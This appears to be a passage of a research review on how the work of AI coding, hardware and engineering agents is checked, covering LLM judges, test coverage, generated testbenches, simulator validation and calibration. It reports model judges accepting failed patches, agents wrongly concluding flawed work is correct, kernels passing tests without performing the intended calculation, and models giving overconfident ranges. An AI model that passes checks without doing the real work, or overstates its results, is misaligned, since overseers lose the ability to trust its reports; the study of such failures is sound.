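| GPT-6 Sol | 77.8% | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% |

These false-accept rates are higher than those for the circuits, but the tasks and the agents being judged were also different, so the comparison doesn't show that newer judges are worse.

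Some of the judges' apparent errors may come from faulty tests. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, re-examine a sample using the maintainers' fix and the tests. It disputed the test result for 23.4% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted. Allowing for such label errors lowered the judges' average false-accept rates by only 2 to 4 percentage points. GPT-5.5 also disputed the result for 49.1% of the passing patches that most judges had rejected, so the judges may have been right about some of those. As a language model itself, GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and no human reviewer had yet labelled the patches.

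The judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than failed patches from the weaker half. Li compared agents on the same problems, so the mix of problems could not explain the difference. The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but that rate rose more slowly, so they were worse at telling correct patches from failed ones when the agents were stronger. The same pattern appeared in eight configurations of a different coding agent, OpenHands, on the same problems. These are correlations among public releases, and they don't show why the stronger agents' failures are more convincing.

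A judge can therefore become less reliable without changing, because the work it scores changes. In one case, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a new configuration. Its success rate on the tests fell by 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. GPT-5 mini scored the new version 8.0 points higher and GPT-6 Sol 9.6 points higher, and both differences looked statistically significant. Three judges each compared 20 pairs of versions, and in eight of the 60 comparisons the judge's scores showed a clear improvement that the tests could not establish. The difference on the tests was also positive in six of those eight, so the usual problem was unjustified confidence in an improvement rather than a reversed result.

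An obvious remedy is to measure the judge's errors on the old version and correct the new version's score. With *r* for recall and *f* for the false-accept rate, as before, and *a* for the share of all work accepted, the estimated success rate is

*p* = (*a* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Suppose the judge accepted 85% of the old agent's correct patches and 60% of its wrong ones, and now accepts 75% of all the new agent's patches. The formula estimates that (0.75 − 0.60) / (0.85 − 0.60), or 60%, of the new agent's patches are correct. But if the judge accepts 65% of the new agent's wrong patches, the true figure is (0.75 − 0.65) / (0.85 − 0.65), or 50%. A 5-point shift in one error rate causes a 10-point error in the result because the formula divides by a small number. In Li's data, this correction raised the average error in comparing two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons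 worse.

### Judges that can look at the result or run it

Giving a judge more evidence helps, but not always enough. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out tasks in desktop programs such as spreadsheets and Blender. Their judge read the log of the agent's actions, picked the steps most likely to contain evidence, examined the screenshots from those steps and could ask for more. They compared it with programmed checks that read the application's actual state, such as the contents of a particular cell. Both used the same checklist.

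On 120 completed runs, the programmed checks agreed with human annotators on the overall verdict 113 times, and the model judge agreed 95 times. Agreement on single checklist items was much closer, at 97.3% for the checks and 92.2% for the judge. A task passes only if every item does, so one misread item can change the verdict. Mistakes that matter can be hard to see on a screen. An agent may type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, or apply formatting to the wrong selection. In a terminal, the relevant line may have scrolled out of view. The agreement figures count wrong passes and wrong failures together, so they don't show what share of wrong work the judge accepted.

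The comparison also favours the programmed checks in two ways. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks that needed visual judgement, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes. They had debugged the checks beforehand, with help from a language model that reviewed 450 trial runs. The model and the checks disagreed on 159 of these runs, and the check was at fault in 76. Before the repairs, the checks agreed with people on 85.2% of the 120 tasks, only about six points more than the judge.

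A judge that can run code should be able to avoid the problem of missing evidence, if it actually runs the code. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) studied simulators that language models had written for factories, computer clusters, and loan and pharmacy workflows. Users ask these simulators what-if questions, such as when an order would finish if one worker were absent. The study compared several ways of deciding whether to trust an answer, including its own tool, Vouch, which changes an input, reruns the simulator and checks whether the output changes as the written rules require. Separately built reference simulators supplied the correct answers.

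When each method accepted the same number of answers, a Claude Haiku 5.5 judge that only read the material accepted 20 wrong ones (1.1%), while Vouch accepted 3. On a smaller sample, a Haiku judge that could also run the simulator accepted 8 wrong answers (again about 1%), while Vouch accepted none. This judge ran the simulator in only 41.8% of cases and decided the rest by reading.

Those percentages look small partly because only 4.4% of the answers were wrong. Most of the wrong answers came from simulators built on one platform. On that platform, whenever a Haiku judge accepted more than 5% of the answers, its error was at least 1.8%. Vouch accepted 81% of the answers there without an error, but it had the advantage of tests its designers had written for these kinds of question.

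The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better, accepting 94.1% of 101 answers by reading alone. Vouch accepted 84.2%, and neither accepted a wrong answer. But the sample contained at most four wrong answers, so it can't show that Sonnet would catch most errors. Reading also helped after a rule change added one worker to a team. Every simulator then failed Vouch's check against recorded history, and Vouch accepted nothing. Haiku worked out its own answers from the written rules, and accepting only answers that matched them covered 47.4% of the questions without an error.

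Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) report the best result for judging by reading alone in *Solver to System*. They took 32 short programs that simulate heat, waves and fluids, and made a copy of each with small defects such as a reversed sign. The defective copies still ran but produced physically impossible results. Gemini 3.7 Flash judged validity with 93% accuracy from reading alone, and letting it run the programs added only 1.9 points. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extended reasoning switched off, gained 9.3 points from running them.

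These were textbook-style programs with defects that a reader can find in the text. In a building design, however, the column sizes may look reasonable while the fault appears only in a calculated number. Better models should therefore close the gap sooner for short programs than for designs whose behaviour takes heavy calculation to predict.

Running a program doesn't guarantee that a judge will explain its faults correctly. In 31% of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly called a program faulty, its explanation missed every real defect, even with extended reasoning. It often identified the strange output but attributed it to the wrong line. Gemini 3.7 Flash always identified at least one of the corrupted lines. Wrong explanations matter when an agent uses them to make repairs.

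### Why wrong work can look right

In Li's randomised experiment on 2,100 combinations of agent and problem, agents' closing messages had no detectable effect on whether judges accepted failed patches. Each judge saw the patch alone, the patch with the agent's own closing message, and the patch with a message the same agent had written about another problem. Judges accepted some failed patches without any message, and adding the agent's own message changed acceptance by between −1.5 and +0.6 points. The experiment didn't test longer records of an agent's work, which contain much more of its reasoning.

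Text inside the work can still mislead a judge. Berman and colleagues replaced the comments in their programs with comments from a different kind of solver. Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning then recognised only 25% of the valid programs, even after it had run them. The swapped comments made it reject good work rather than accept bad work, but the result shows that a weak judge can rely heavily on a program's comments. Gemini 3.7 Flash was largely unaffected.

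A judge may also make the same mistake as the agent whose work it checks. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues found that six simulators of a loan process, built separately by two Claude models on one platform, all ignored a change in the probability of taking one route. All six gave 47,253 seconds instead of the correct 207,014. A judge that misread the rules in the same way would miss the error.

There is little direct evidence of such shared errors in judges. Li reanalysed published verdicts on web-browsing agents, including 14 cases in which a judge assessed its own model family, and found three notable results. A Claude judge was more lenient with Claude's failures, a Qwen judge accepted more of Qwen's successes, and a Llama judge was harsher on Llama's failures. Different families seem to make somewhat different mistakes. Alvanaki and colleagues found 19 cases in which a formal tool had proved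 circuits from all four model families equivalent, and the shared design was correct in 18 of them.

In Li's data, judges' false acceptance rate for software patches was 38 to 48 points higher on problems that no other agent had solved than on problems that every other agent had solved. This could mean that judges and agents misunderstand the same difficult reports, or that the tests for those problems wrongly fail good patches. The relationship was reversed on the web-browsing tasks, so it isn't a general rule.

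Sometimes a judge and an execution check disagree because they measure different things. Li also had GPT-6 Sol judge customer-service conversations, where the ground truth was whether the customer database ended in the right state. It rejected 79% of the successful conversations. On the retail tasks, it scored GPT-4o 17.8 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the database results put GPT-4o 9.0 points below. The company policy in these tasks prohibited agents from calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule constantly and GPT-4o rarely did, but the database check didn't test for it. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 31.7% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations. If the person who set the task cared about the rule, those rejections were correct and the database check missed a real fault.

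## Which faults get through a check that did run the work?

A run reveals a fault only if the test supplies an input that triggers the fault, starts from a state in which the fault matters, and measures something the fault changes. Somebody has to choose the inputs, starting states and measurements in advance, and the test misses any fault outside those choices. Test coverage has two common measures. Code coverage is the share of the code that runs during the tests, usually counted in lines or branches. For functional coverage, an engineer lists situations based on the specification, and the measure is the share of them that the tests produce.

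### A pump controller with full code coverage

García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, had agents program a pump that fills a tank. The pump must switch on when the level falls below 30 and off when it rises above 80. Anywhere in between, it must stay as it was. Written as a circuit, a faulty version could look like this:

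```verilog
module pump_control(input clk, input [6:0] level,
                    output reg pump);
  initial pump = 0;
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (level < 30)      pump <= 1;
    else if (level > 80) pump <= 0;
    else                 pump <= 0;  // should keep its old value
endmodule
```

Suppose a testbench sets the level to 20, then 90, then 50:

| Level | Pump before | Correct result | Faulty circuit |
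|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | off | on | on |
| 90 | on | off | off |
| 50 | off | off | off |

The circuit passes. Every line has run and each condition has been both true and false, so line and branch coverage are both 100%. The fault appears only if the level goes from 20 straight to 50, when the pump should stay on but this circuit turns it off.

Functional coverage would show the gap. The level has three ranges and the pump is either on or off beforehand, which makes six situations. The test produces three of them, and the fault is in one of the others.

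But a list can also be incomplete. The specification for this task requires the pump to switch off if the sensor has sent nothing for more than a second. The circuit contains no code for that, and code coverage measures only the code that exists. None of the six situations includes a silent sensor either. An engineer could correct the faulty line, test all six situations and report 100% on both measures, and the tank would still overflow when the sensor's cable breaks.

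García-Carrasco and colleagues warn that agents can wrongly conclude that their work is correct in this way, by testing the low and high thresholds but forgetting the middle range or the timeout. They don't measure how often this happens, but they report how often agents ran their own tests before submitting, across five control tasks with three attempts at each. GPT-5.4 averaged 2.6 test runs per attempt and passed the hidden tests in 14 of 15 attempts, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B averaged 38.5 and passed in 2 of 15. Both models are now old and they differ greatly in ability, but the number of test runs was clearly no guide to whether the work was right.

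### A light sensor stuck in one mode

Firmware has the same problem, and an agent at a text terminal also can't shine a lamp on a sensor or press a button. EmbedGym, the simulated hardware that Zhao and colleagues built, lets the agent simulate these actions. An emulator runs the same compiled program that would go onto the board, instruction by instruction, and connects it to software models of 41 components. The agent has three commands. `set` changes a physical quantity such as temperature, `do` triggers an event such as a button press, and `read` returns the state of a pin, a display or the printed output. Each command specifies a time. When the emulated processor's clock reaches that time, the simulator pauses the processor, carries out the command and resumes the program, so the result doesn't depend on the host computer's speed.

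One example is a sensor that can measure either ultraviolet or ambient light. The program had to switch between the two modes every second and print both readings. The agent wrote the wrong bit to the sensor's control register when switching to ultraviolet, so the sensor stayed in ambient mode and the ultraviolet reading was always zero.

With only a compiler, the agent saw no errors and submitted the program. When it could also run the program and read the printed text, it saw repeated readings of 0 for ultraviolet and 45,000 for ambient light. A working sensor in a room with no ultraviolet source would give the same readings, so the agent concluded that the code was fine. With full access, the agent set the ultraviolet light to 1,500 and the ambient light to 49,380. Two seconds later the program printed the new ambient value but still gave 0 for ultraviolet, which could only be a fault.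 The agent found and corrected the wrong bit, and both readings were right when it repeated the test.

The 19.9% failure rate for programs written with only a compiler is an average over the whole benchmark. The rate ranged from 6.7% to 39.0% between models, and reached 73% for one model on one combination of processor and framework.

Letting agents run their programs without changing any inputs turned 7.1% of the attempts from failures into passes, but also 6.1% from passes into failures. Zhao and colleagues blame idle readings that led agents to break working code, although separate attempts at the same task would differ somewhat anyway. The benefit of changing the inputs depended on what the program had to respond to. Among the attempts that had failed with only a compiler, these shares passed with more access:

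| What the program responds to | Run and read the text | Change inputs as well |
|---|---|---|
| Analogue sensors | 29% | 83% |
| Buttons and serial messages | 34% | 63% |
| Sensors on a data bus | 43% | 64% |
| Other devices on a network | 21% | 27% |

An analogue sensor at rest gives one constant voltage, which doesn't show whether the program scales it correctly. Network programs gained least from the extra access because server replies produce informative output without it.

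Older benchmarks for firmware agents used the weaker checks to measure success. Zhao and colleagues ran their hidden tests on firmware that had passed those checks. Of the programs accepted because they compiled, 29.0% to 38.7% failed the hidden tests, depending on the processor. Another benchmark also ran each program and read status messages that a language model had inserted into it. Of the programs accepted that way, 24.9% to 37.6% failed, so running them improved the check very little.

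An agent with full access can still miss a fault because it has to think of the right test. In 96.8% of the 501 attempts that failed with full access, the agent had run the simulator with its own inputs. In 34.9% of the failures, it had tried only normal inputs and never the edge case that broke the program.

The hidden tests are also limited. They average about 2.5 input changes and 4.6 checks on the result per task (1,485 and 2,749 over 598 tasks). The close agreement with physical boards (98.3%, including all 30 programs that had passed) is good evidence that the simulated parts behave like real ones. It is weaker evidence that the tests catch most faults, since a fault that no input triggers would stay hidden on a real board too.

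### Thousands of random numbers, one kind of input

Random inputs seem to avoid the risk that a person forgets a case. KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write GPU kernels (small programs that run in parallel on a graphics processor), filled the input tensors (arrays of numbers) with random values and compared the kernel's output with that of a trusted implementation.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that the original tests varied only the values in the tensors, not their shape or arrangement in memory. To see what these tests missed, they had a language model, o3-mini, look for flaws in three kernels for each of the simplest tasks and write a test for each flaw. They checked the new tests by hand, then ran them on all the kernels from an earlier project. The original tests had overestimated the share of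 correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

The figure comes from one project's kernels and depends on what a kernel is for. A kernel that fails on some tensor sizes may still suit someone who needs a fast routine for one fixed size, but the failure matters a great deal to someone adding the kernel to a shared library. The benchmark's tests could not distinguish between these two uses.

Some tasks let a kernel pass without doing the intended calculation. The function relu(*x* − 2) subtracts 2 from each number and replaces any negative result with 0. If the random inputs lie between 0 and 1, the correct output is always 0, so a kernel that only writes zeros will pass every test. A few inputs above 2 would expose it. Another task computes mean(softmax(*x*)). Softmax turns *n* numbers into *n* positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is 1/*n* for every input. A kernel that always returns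 1/*n* is therefore correct, and no test could show whether its author knew how to compute a softmax.

Zhu and colleagues also describe a faulty patch that passed its test in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. A plotting library was supposed to ignore points with a missing *x* or *y* value when fitting a curve. One agent's patch deleted the missing values from the two lists separately. It passed because every incomplete point in the test data lacked both values. If a point lacks only its *y* value, the lists end up with different lengths and the program stops with an error.

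### When a language model writes the testbench

Designers often have no trusted testbench for a new circuit, so they may ask a language model to write one. A common next step is to generate many candidate circuits, run them on this testbench and group those that give the same outputs. A large group containing circuits from several language models looks like a safe choice.

Alvanaki and colleagues tested how far this depends on the testbench. For each task, they kept the same 20 candidate circuits from their four model families and changed only which model wrote the testbench. They accepted a task's largest group if it contained circuits from all four families, then scored it with the benchmark's official tests. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the testbenches, 43% of the accepted groups were correct, compared with 84% when either Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-OSS-120B wrote them.

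An encoder that turns 64-bit blocks of data into 66-bit blocks shows how the weaker testbenches failed. Sixteen of the 20 candidate circuits passed the official tests, but Claude's testbench never produced the inputs on which the other four behaved differently, so all 20 ended up in one group. The scoring somewhat overstates the failure, because a group counted as correct only if every circuit in it passed. A circuit picked at random from this group would have worked four times out of five. The 43% therefore doesn't mean that more than half of the circuits in the accepted groups were broken.

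Testbenches can fail in the other direction too. For another task, GPT-OSS wrote a testbench that got stuck after resetting the circuit and produced no groups, even though every candidate had compiled.

Equivalence checking removes the testbench from this procedure. Alvanaki and colleagues used the commercial tool JasperGold to compare pairs of candidates, and put two circuits in the same group only if a chain of proofs connected them. If the tool ran into an error or could not decide, the circuits stayed apart. The number of model families in the largest group then served as a measure of confidence:

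| Families in the largest group | Tasks accepted | Correct | Precision | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 19 | 18 | 94.7% | 27% |
| At least three | 23 | 20 | 87.0% | 33% |
| At least two | 34 | 29 | 85.3% | 49% |
| Any number | 70 | 44 | 62.9% | 100% |

(Precision is the share of accepted tasks that are correct, so 94.7% means a false share of acceptances of 5.3%. The paper calls the last column "coverage", which has nothing to do with test coverage.)

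With only 19 accepted tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the top row runs from 75% to 99%. That range includes the 84% that the better testbenches achieved, so the experiment doesn't establish that formal agreement beats a good testbench. The stronger argument for formal agreement is that a designer can't tell beforehand whether a generated testbench will be good. When the researchers left out one model family at a time, agreement among the remaining three was still correct for 90% to 100% of the accepted tasks.

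The drawback is that the method gives no verdict on nearly three quarters of the tasks, probably including most of the hard ones. Generating more candidates raised the share of tasks accepted from 14% with one circuit per family to 27% with five, but most of the gain came from the first three circuits.

The proofs also show only that the circuits behave alike. In the one accepted task that was wrong, all four families had produced the same wrong circuit. "Correct" in this table means that a circuit passed the official tests, which are themselves simulations with chosen inputs.

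### A building rule that no simulation checked

Of the building-design agent's designs, 91.28% were within its loop's limits, but only 35.64% passed every check. Much of the drop is due to a rule on beam proportions that the loop did not enforce.

The Chinese building code requires the clear span of a beam (the gap between the columns at its ends) to be at least four times its depth. In the template that Jiang and colleagues used, the beam depth is normally 0.8 times the column width. If the columns stand 6 metres apart, measured from centre to centre, the ratio is

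(6 − *b*) / 0.8*b*

where *b* is the column width in metres. For 1.2-metre columns the beams are 0.96 metres deep with a clear span of 4.8 metres, a ratio of 5. With 1.5-metre columns the depth grows to 1.2 metres and the span shrinks to 4.5, which gives 3.75 and breaks the rule.

The agent tried thick columns, which make a building stiffer, before it considered adding a wall or a core. It therefore kept producing designs that swayed very little but had beams of a forbidden shape. Of the designs that met the limits in the loop, 50.8% satisfied the beam rule, 66.6% passed the held-out earthquake simulation and 76.7% passed the held-out wind simulation.

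On a separate set of 59 buildings, every system that Jiang and colleagues tested broke the rule in a large share of its otherwise acceptable designs, from 43% for the best system to 72% for their own. Shallower beams would have fixed 123 of their system's 126 violations.

Checking the rule takes one line of arithmetic and no simulation. When the researchers moved it into the loop, the agent reduced the beam depth or limited the column width before each call to the engine. The results below are shares of all 390 answers, with one language model:

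| | Rule outside the loop | Rule inside the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Met the limits in the loop | 91.28% | 61.54% |
| Passed the earthquake check | 60.77% | 51.79% |
| Passed the wind check | 70.00% | 53.59% |
| Satisfied the beam rule | 46.41% | 61.54% |
| Passed everything | 35.64% | 45.38% |
| Concrete used | 5,610 m³ | 5,032 m³ |

After the change, the pass rate inside the loop fell by almost 30 points because many designs had passed only by breaking the rule. The number of designs that passed everything rose by more than a quarter, so comparing the two versions by the pass rate inside the loop would have favored the worse one. Among the designs the loop accepted, the share that went on to pass everything rose from 39% to 74%.

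The checks still leave out the building-code limit on how heavily a column may be compressed. Jiang and colleagues could not check it because their set-up doesn't report the forces in individual members. The earthquake check uses only one recorded earthquake per design, applied in one horizontal direction. The 45.38% is the share that passed these checks, and the share that an engineer could approve for construction may be lower.

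### Factory models that run and give wrong answers

Agents also write simulators, and a successful run is then very little evidence that the simulator is correct. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 build simulation models of factories from short written descriptions. Each simulation steps through events, such as a part arriving or a machine finishing, and predicts quantities like hourly output. The 18 tasks ranged from a single machine to published production lines.

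The researchers wrote a correct reference model for each task, then ran both it and the agent's model 100 times. To count as valid, the agent's model had to match the reference within 5% on output and on how busy machines and people were, and within 15% on queue contents and waiting times. Of 243 attempts, 207 were valid. Six ran out of token budget, and the other 30 produced models that built and ran but gave wrong results.

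An automatic gate built each model and ran it briefly to see whether it crashed or got stuck. The gate was active in 216 of the attempts and stopped none of them. The 30 wrong models contained these errors:

| Error | Models |
|---|---|
| Counted an operator as working during breaks | 15 |
| Doubled a demand figure that was already doubled | 9 |
| Used the wrong unit of time | 3 |
| Added a priority rule that nobody had asked for | 2 |
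| Handled a forklift differently from the description | 1 |

In the most common error, the agent stopped two machines for the operator's break but did not stop the operator. The operator stayed assigned to a half-finished part, so the simulator counted the break as work and reported the operator as busy 94% of the time instead of 88%. Output and queue lengths were correct, so a check of only those would have passed the model.

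Two of the models with the wrong unit treated minutes as hours. Both still gave the best way to divide buffer space between machines, but their predicted output was 60 times too low. A manager who wanted only the best layout would still have received the right answer.

The agents are less clearly to blame for doubling the demand. The task said that demand "has doubled", but the starting model it supplied already included the increase. All nine attempts doubled it again. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira class this as an ambiguous specification, and running the model could not have shown which reading was right.

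To see what the gate could catch, they also planted 45 defects in correct models. The gate rejected four, all missing connections that halted a production line. Wrong routes, capacities and units don't stop a model from running. Comparison with the reference model caught 32.

A new factory rarely has a reference model, so the researchers also wrote eight checks that need only the model being tested. One confirms that no parts vanish. Another applies Little's law, by which the average number of parts in a system equals their arrival rate times the average time they spend there. Together, the checks flagged 16 of the 30 wrong models and raised false alarms on 21 of the 207 valid ones.

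That result is weaker than it looks. The researchers wrote the checks after seeing how the agents failed, and a single check, that nobody should be working at a stopped machine, caught all 15 operator errors. The sixteenth flag appeared only because the test run was short and was unrelated to the actual fault. The checks found none of the other kinds of error, because the models with those errors were internally consistent but described the wrong factory. On the 45 planted defects, which the checks had not been written around, they caught 11, all of which the gate or the reference comparison had also caught.

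The reference that a result is checked against can also be wrong. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt a published model of a welding workshop that makes steel foundations for offshore wind turbines. The original, built by experts, predicted 4.84 working days per foundation, while three versions that the agent wrote separately in Python predicted between 5.11 and 5.14. Their agreement led the researchers to go through the published model stage by stage, and they found that one assembly step reserved the wrong crane. The agreement alone didn't prove the published model wrong, because all three versions came from the same AI model and the same description, and the loan-process simulators that two Claude models built for Abdul-Muumin and colleagues had also agreed on a wrong answer.

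With that corrected, the published model predicted 4.98 days. Nine new models that the agent built from the corrected description came within 0.4% of that prediction. Before the correction, the agent had also built models in the researchers' own simulator, and the ones closest to the published figure simplified some of the workshop's rules. Scoring by agreement with the experts would have ranked these simplified models above ones that followed the description more faithfully.

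## What happens when the simulator is wrong about the world?

A test with well-chosen inputs and measurements still gives a wrong verdict if the simulator computes the wrong behaviour. The simulator may solve its equations inaccurately, which verification checks for, or it may use the wrong equations for the object, which validation checks for.

Suppose a heater warms the front of a plate while air cools the back. Once the temperatures settle, the difference between front and back is

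difference = heat flow × thickness / conductivity

For a heat flow of 500 watts per square metre, a thickness of 1 cm and a conductivity of 0.5 watts per metre per degree, the temperature difference across the plate is 500 × 0.01 / 0.5 = 10 °C. A simulator that also gives 10 °C passes this verification test. Now suppose the real plate is two pieces glued together, and the glue adds another 2.5 °C. The simulator's result is then too low, although its arithmetic is right. An engineer who doesn't know about the glue could make the simulator match the measured 12.5 °C exactly by lowering the conductivity to 0.4, which is 20% below the true value.

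Developers often verify a simulator by running it on problems with known exact answers. In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory required their heat simulator to match the exact temperature of a steadily heated plate within 0.01% and to account for all the heat to one part in a billion. They also checked that smaller steps reduced the error at the rate theory predicts. One such test is not enough, because with one setting too loose, the simulator still accounted for all the heat but got temperatures wrong by more than half a degree.

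Language models are not a good substitute for these tests. Berman and colleagues gave eight open-weight models the code, equation, description and numerical output of a physical system, and asked whether all four agreed. The models reported a mismatch in 63% of the cases with faulty code, but also in 47% of the cases where nothing was wrong. When the code was right but the numbers came from a faulty version of it, they reported a mismatch in 88% of cases.

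Verification mainly has to catch errors caused by coarse resolution. A simulator divides space and time into small steps, and in the Livermore simulator a coarse grid changed the early rise in surface temperature by more than 10%. Validation has to catch three other kinds of error. The simulator may leave out some of the physics, as with the glue. A parameter may be wrong, such as the weight of an object that a robot has to push. Or someone may use the simulator outside the range where it works. For example, a fixed conductivity is a good approximation for gentle heating, but not for strong heating of a material that conducts better when hot. Simulators of digital parts can largely avoid these problems, as EmbedGym's close agreement with physical boards shows, but heat, friction and contact are harder to model.

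### Measuring a plate with a flawed simulator

Weston and colleagues built their benchmark to test whether agents notice such errors. An agent receives a plate of unknown material, the results of one heating experiment and a simulator. It can design four more experiments by choosing the heater's power, the duration and the positions of the thermometers. It then reports the plate's conductivity, heat capacity and rate of heat loss to the air, each with a range it is 95% sure contains the true value. It also predicts the result of an experiment it cannot run, with three times the permitted power and duration.

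Nobody tells the agent what is wrong. In some tasks the simulator's steps are too coarse, or the data cannot determine all three values. In others the simulator lacks some physics: the plate has a glued joint, conducts differently when hot, radiates heat from its front or loses heat through its sides. Some tasks combine coarse steps with missing physics, and some offer several simulators, of which at most one is right. In about 30% of the tasks nothing is wrong, so an agent can't do well by always assuming something is.

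Each range gets an interval score, and lower is better:

score = width of the range + 40 × distance by which it misses the truth

Both distances are measured in base-10 logarithms. In one practice task the true conductivity was 0.70, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported a range from 0.80 to 1.75. The width is log(1.75/0.80) = 0.34 and the miss is log(0.80/0.70) = 0.058, so the score is 0.34 + 40 × 0.058 = 2.66. GPT-6 Astra reported 0.68 to 0.72, which contains the true value, so its score is just the width, 0.025. A much wider range of 0.35 to 1.40 would score 0.60, much worse than Astra's score but much better than Opus's.

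The factor of 40 makes an honest range score best on average. Raising the top of a range slightly adds that amount to the score, but subtracts 40 times as much if the truth lies above the range. Raising it therefore lowers the expected score until the chance that the truth lies above falls to 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The same is true of lowering the bottom, so the best range has a 95% chance of containing the truth.

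Nine models each attempted 93 tasks three times. In 38 of the tasks the simulator lacked some physics and the agent had no correct alternative. On those tasks, with each model's default settings, the results were:

| Model | Ranges that held the truth | Interval score | Named the missing effect | Ran a low-power experiment | Based its answer on one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 0.020 | 89% | 50% | 94% |
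| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 0.037 | 66% | 70% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 0.77 | 35% | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 0.75 | 25% | 42% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 1.35 | 14% | 7% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 1.39 | 3% | 17% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 1.43 | 14% | 31% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 2.07 | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 1.76 | 0% | 28% | 1% |

Seven of the nine models were therefore badly overconfident, with the true value inside their 95% ranges in only 20% to 62% of cases. The Claude 5.5 models failed despite having the basic skill, since their ranges always contained the true value when coarse steps were the only problem and when one of the several simulators on offer was right. When none was right, their ranges contained it in only 15% to 30% of cases, although only three tasks tested this.

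Astra and the current Claude models also predicted the extra experiment within their stated ranges every time the simulator was missing physics, so a check of those predictions alone would have passed them all. A wrong conductivity can make up for glue missing from the simulator in predictions about the same plate, but it would mislead an engineer who used the number to design a different part.

### Experiments in which the simulator is right

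The two successful models, Fable and Astra, often chose experiments in which the missing physics hardly mattered. They didn't succeed by giving wide ranges. Astra's typical error was about 0.2%, compared with 17% for Opus, and its ranges were no wider than Opus's.

In the practice task above, the material conducted better as it warmed, but the simulator assumed a fixed conductivity. Opus heated the plate hard every time, got a different conductivity from each experiment, and reported a compromise of 1.2. Extrapolating its two results to zero heating would have given 0.71, almost exactly the true value at room temperature. Astra also ran experiments with gentle heating, where the conductivity barely changes and the simulator is nearly correct.

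Other simulator flaws need different experiments. A short experiment ends before much heat escapes through the sides, and thermometers inside the plate can locate a joint and measure the conductivity on either side of it. Astra usually based its answer on a single dataset that the simulator reproduced to within about 1.4 times the measurement noise. Opus tended to pool several datasets, and the typical mismatch between the simulator and the data was 21 times the noise.

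An agent could name the effect missing from the simulator and still give a wrong answer. When Opus correctly named the effect, its ranges contained the true value in only 77% of cases. Astra's ranges contained it in 82% of cases even when Astra did not name the effect. A grader that rewarded good explanations would therefore overrate Opus.

Advice only partly helped the three Claude 5.5 models. Telling them to widen their ranges changed nothing. Telling them Astra's strategy improved their interval scores by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5, and the improvement held up on new tasks. But the overall share of ranges that contained the true value rose by at most seven percentage points, because the ranges narrowed as the estimates improved. For materials whose conductivity changes with temperature, the strategy raised Opus's share from 73% to 98%. It did little for glued joints or heat loss through the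 sides, where turning down the heater isn't enough.

More reasoning made a larger difference for these models. At its second-highest reasoning setting, Opus wrote about 47,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per task instead of 3,500. Its ranges then contained the true value in 97% of cases, and its interval score improved 28-fold. It still ran gentle experiments in only 32% of attempts, and seems to have improved mainly by choosing more carefully which data to trust. At the maximum setting, its ranges contained the true value in 93% of cases, a drop mostly due to attempts that hit the token limit before submitting an answer.

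Longer reasoning does not help every model. Qwen wrote about 70,000 tokens per task by default and was still right only 38% of the time. Sonnet 4.5, Gemma and Muse did not measurably improve at their highest reasoning settings, although Sonnet 4.5 and Muse did not reason much longer at those settings. Fable, however, fell from 99% to 80% at its lowest setting.

The "real" plate in all these tasks is itself a simulation, with finer steps and the extra physics added, so Weston and colleagues know the true values exactly. But the agents faced only flaws that the researchers had thought of, and well-behaved random noise in the thermometers. A physical sample could have several defects at once, or one that nobody had considered. The results are good evidence of how agents handle a known kind of modelling error, but weaker evidence of how they would do in a laboratory.

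### Why the best-looking design is overrated

Engineering agents often try many designs and keep the one with the best score, which favours designs that the simulator overrates. Suppose 100 designs are equally good, and the simulator gives each a score equal to its true quality plus a random error with standard deviation *s*. Only the errors differ, so the winner is the design with the largest error. If the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the largest of 100 averages about 2.5*s*. The average grows slowly with the number of attempts:

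| Designs tried | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the winner | 0 | 1.5*s* | 2.5*s* | 3.2*s* | 3.9*s* |

Real designs differ in quality, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If true quality varies as much as the errors do, the winner's score is about 3.5*s* above the average of all 100. On average, half of that lead is simulator error, so the winner's score is still about 1.8*s* too high.

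This matters most when the safety margin is thin. Suppose *s* is 2 percentage points and all 100 designs are truly 1% inside the limit. The design that scores best in the simulator will appear to be about 6% inside. An engineer who requires a 5% margin would accept it, even though its true margin is only 1%.

Designs that break the limit can pass in the same way. A design that exceeds the limit by 5% has a 0.6% chance of passing a single check with this amount of error. If an agent tries 100 such designs, the chance that at least one passes is 46%.

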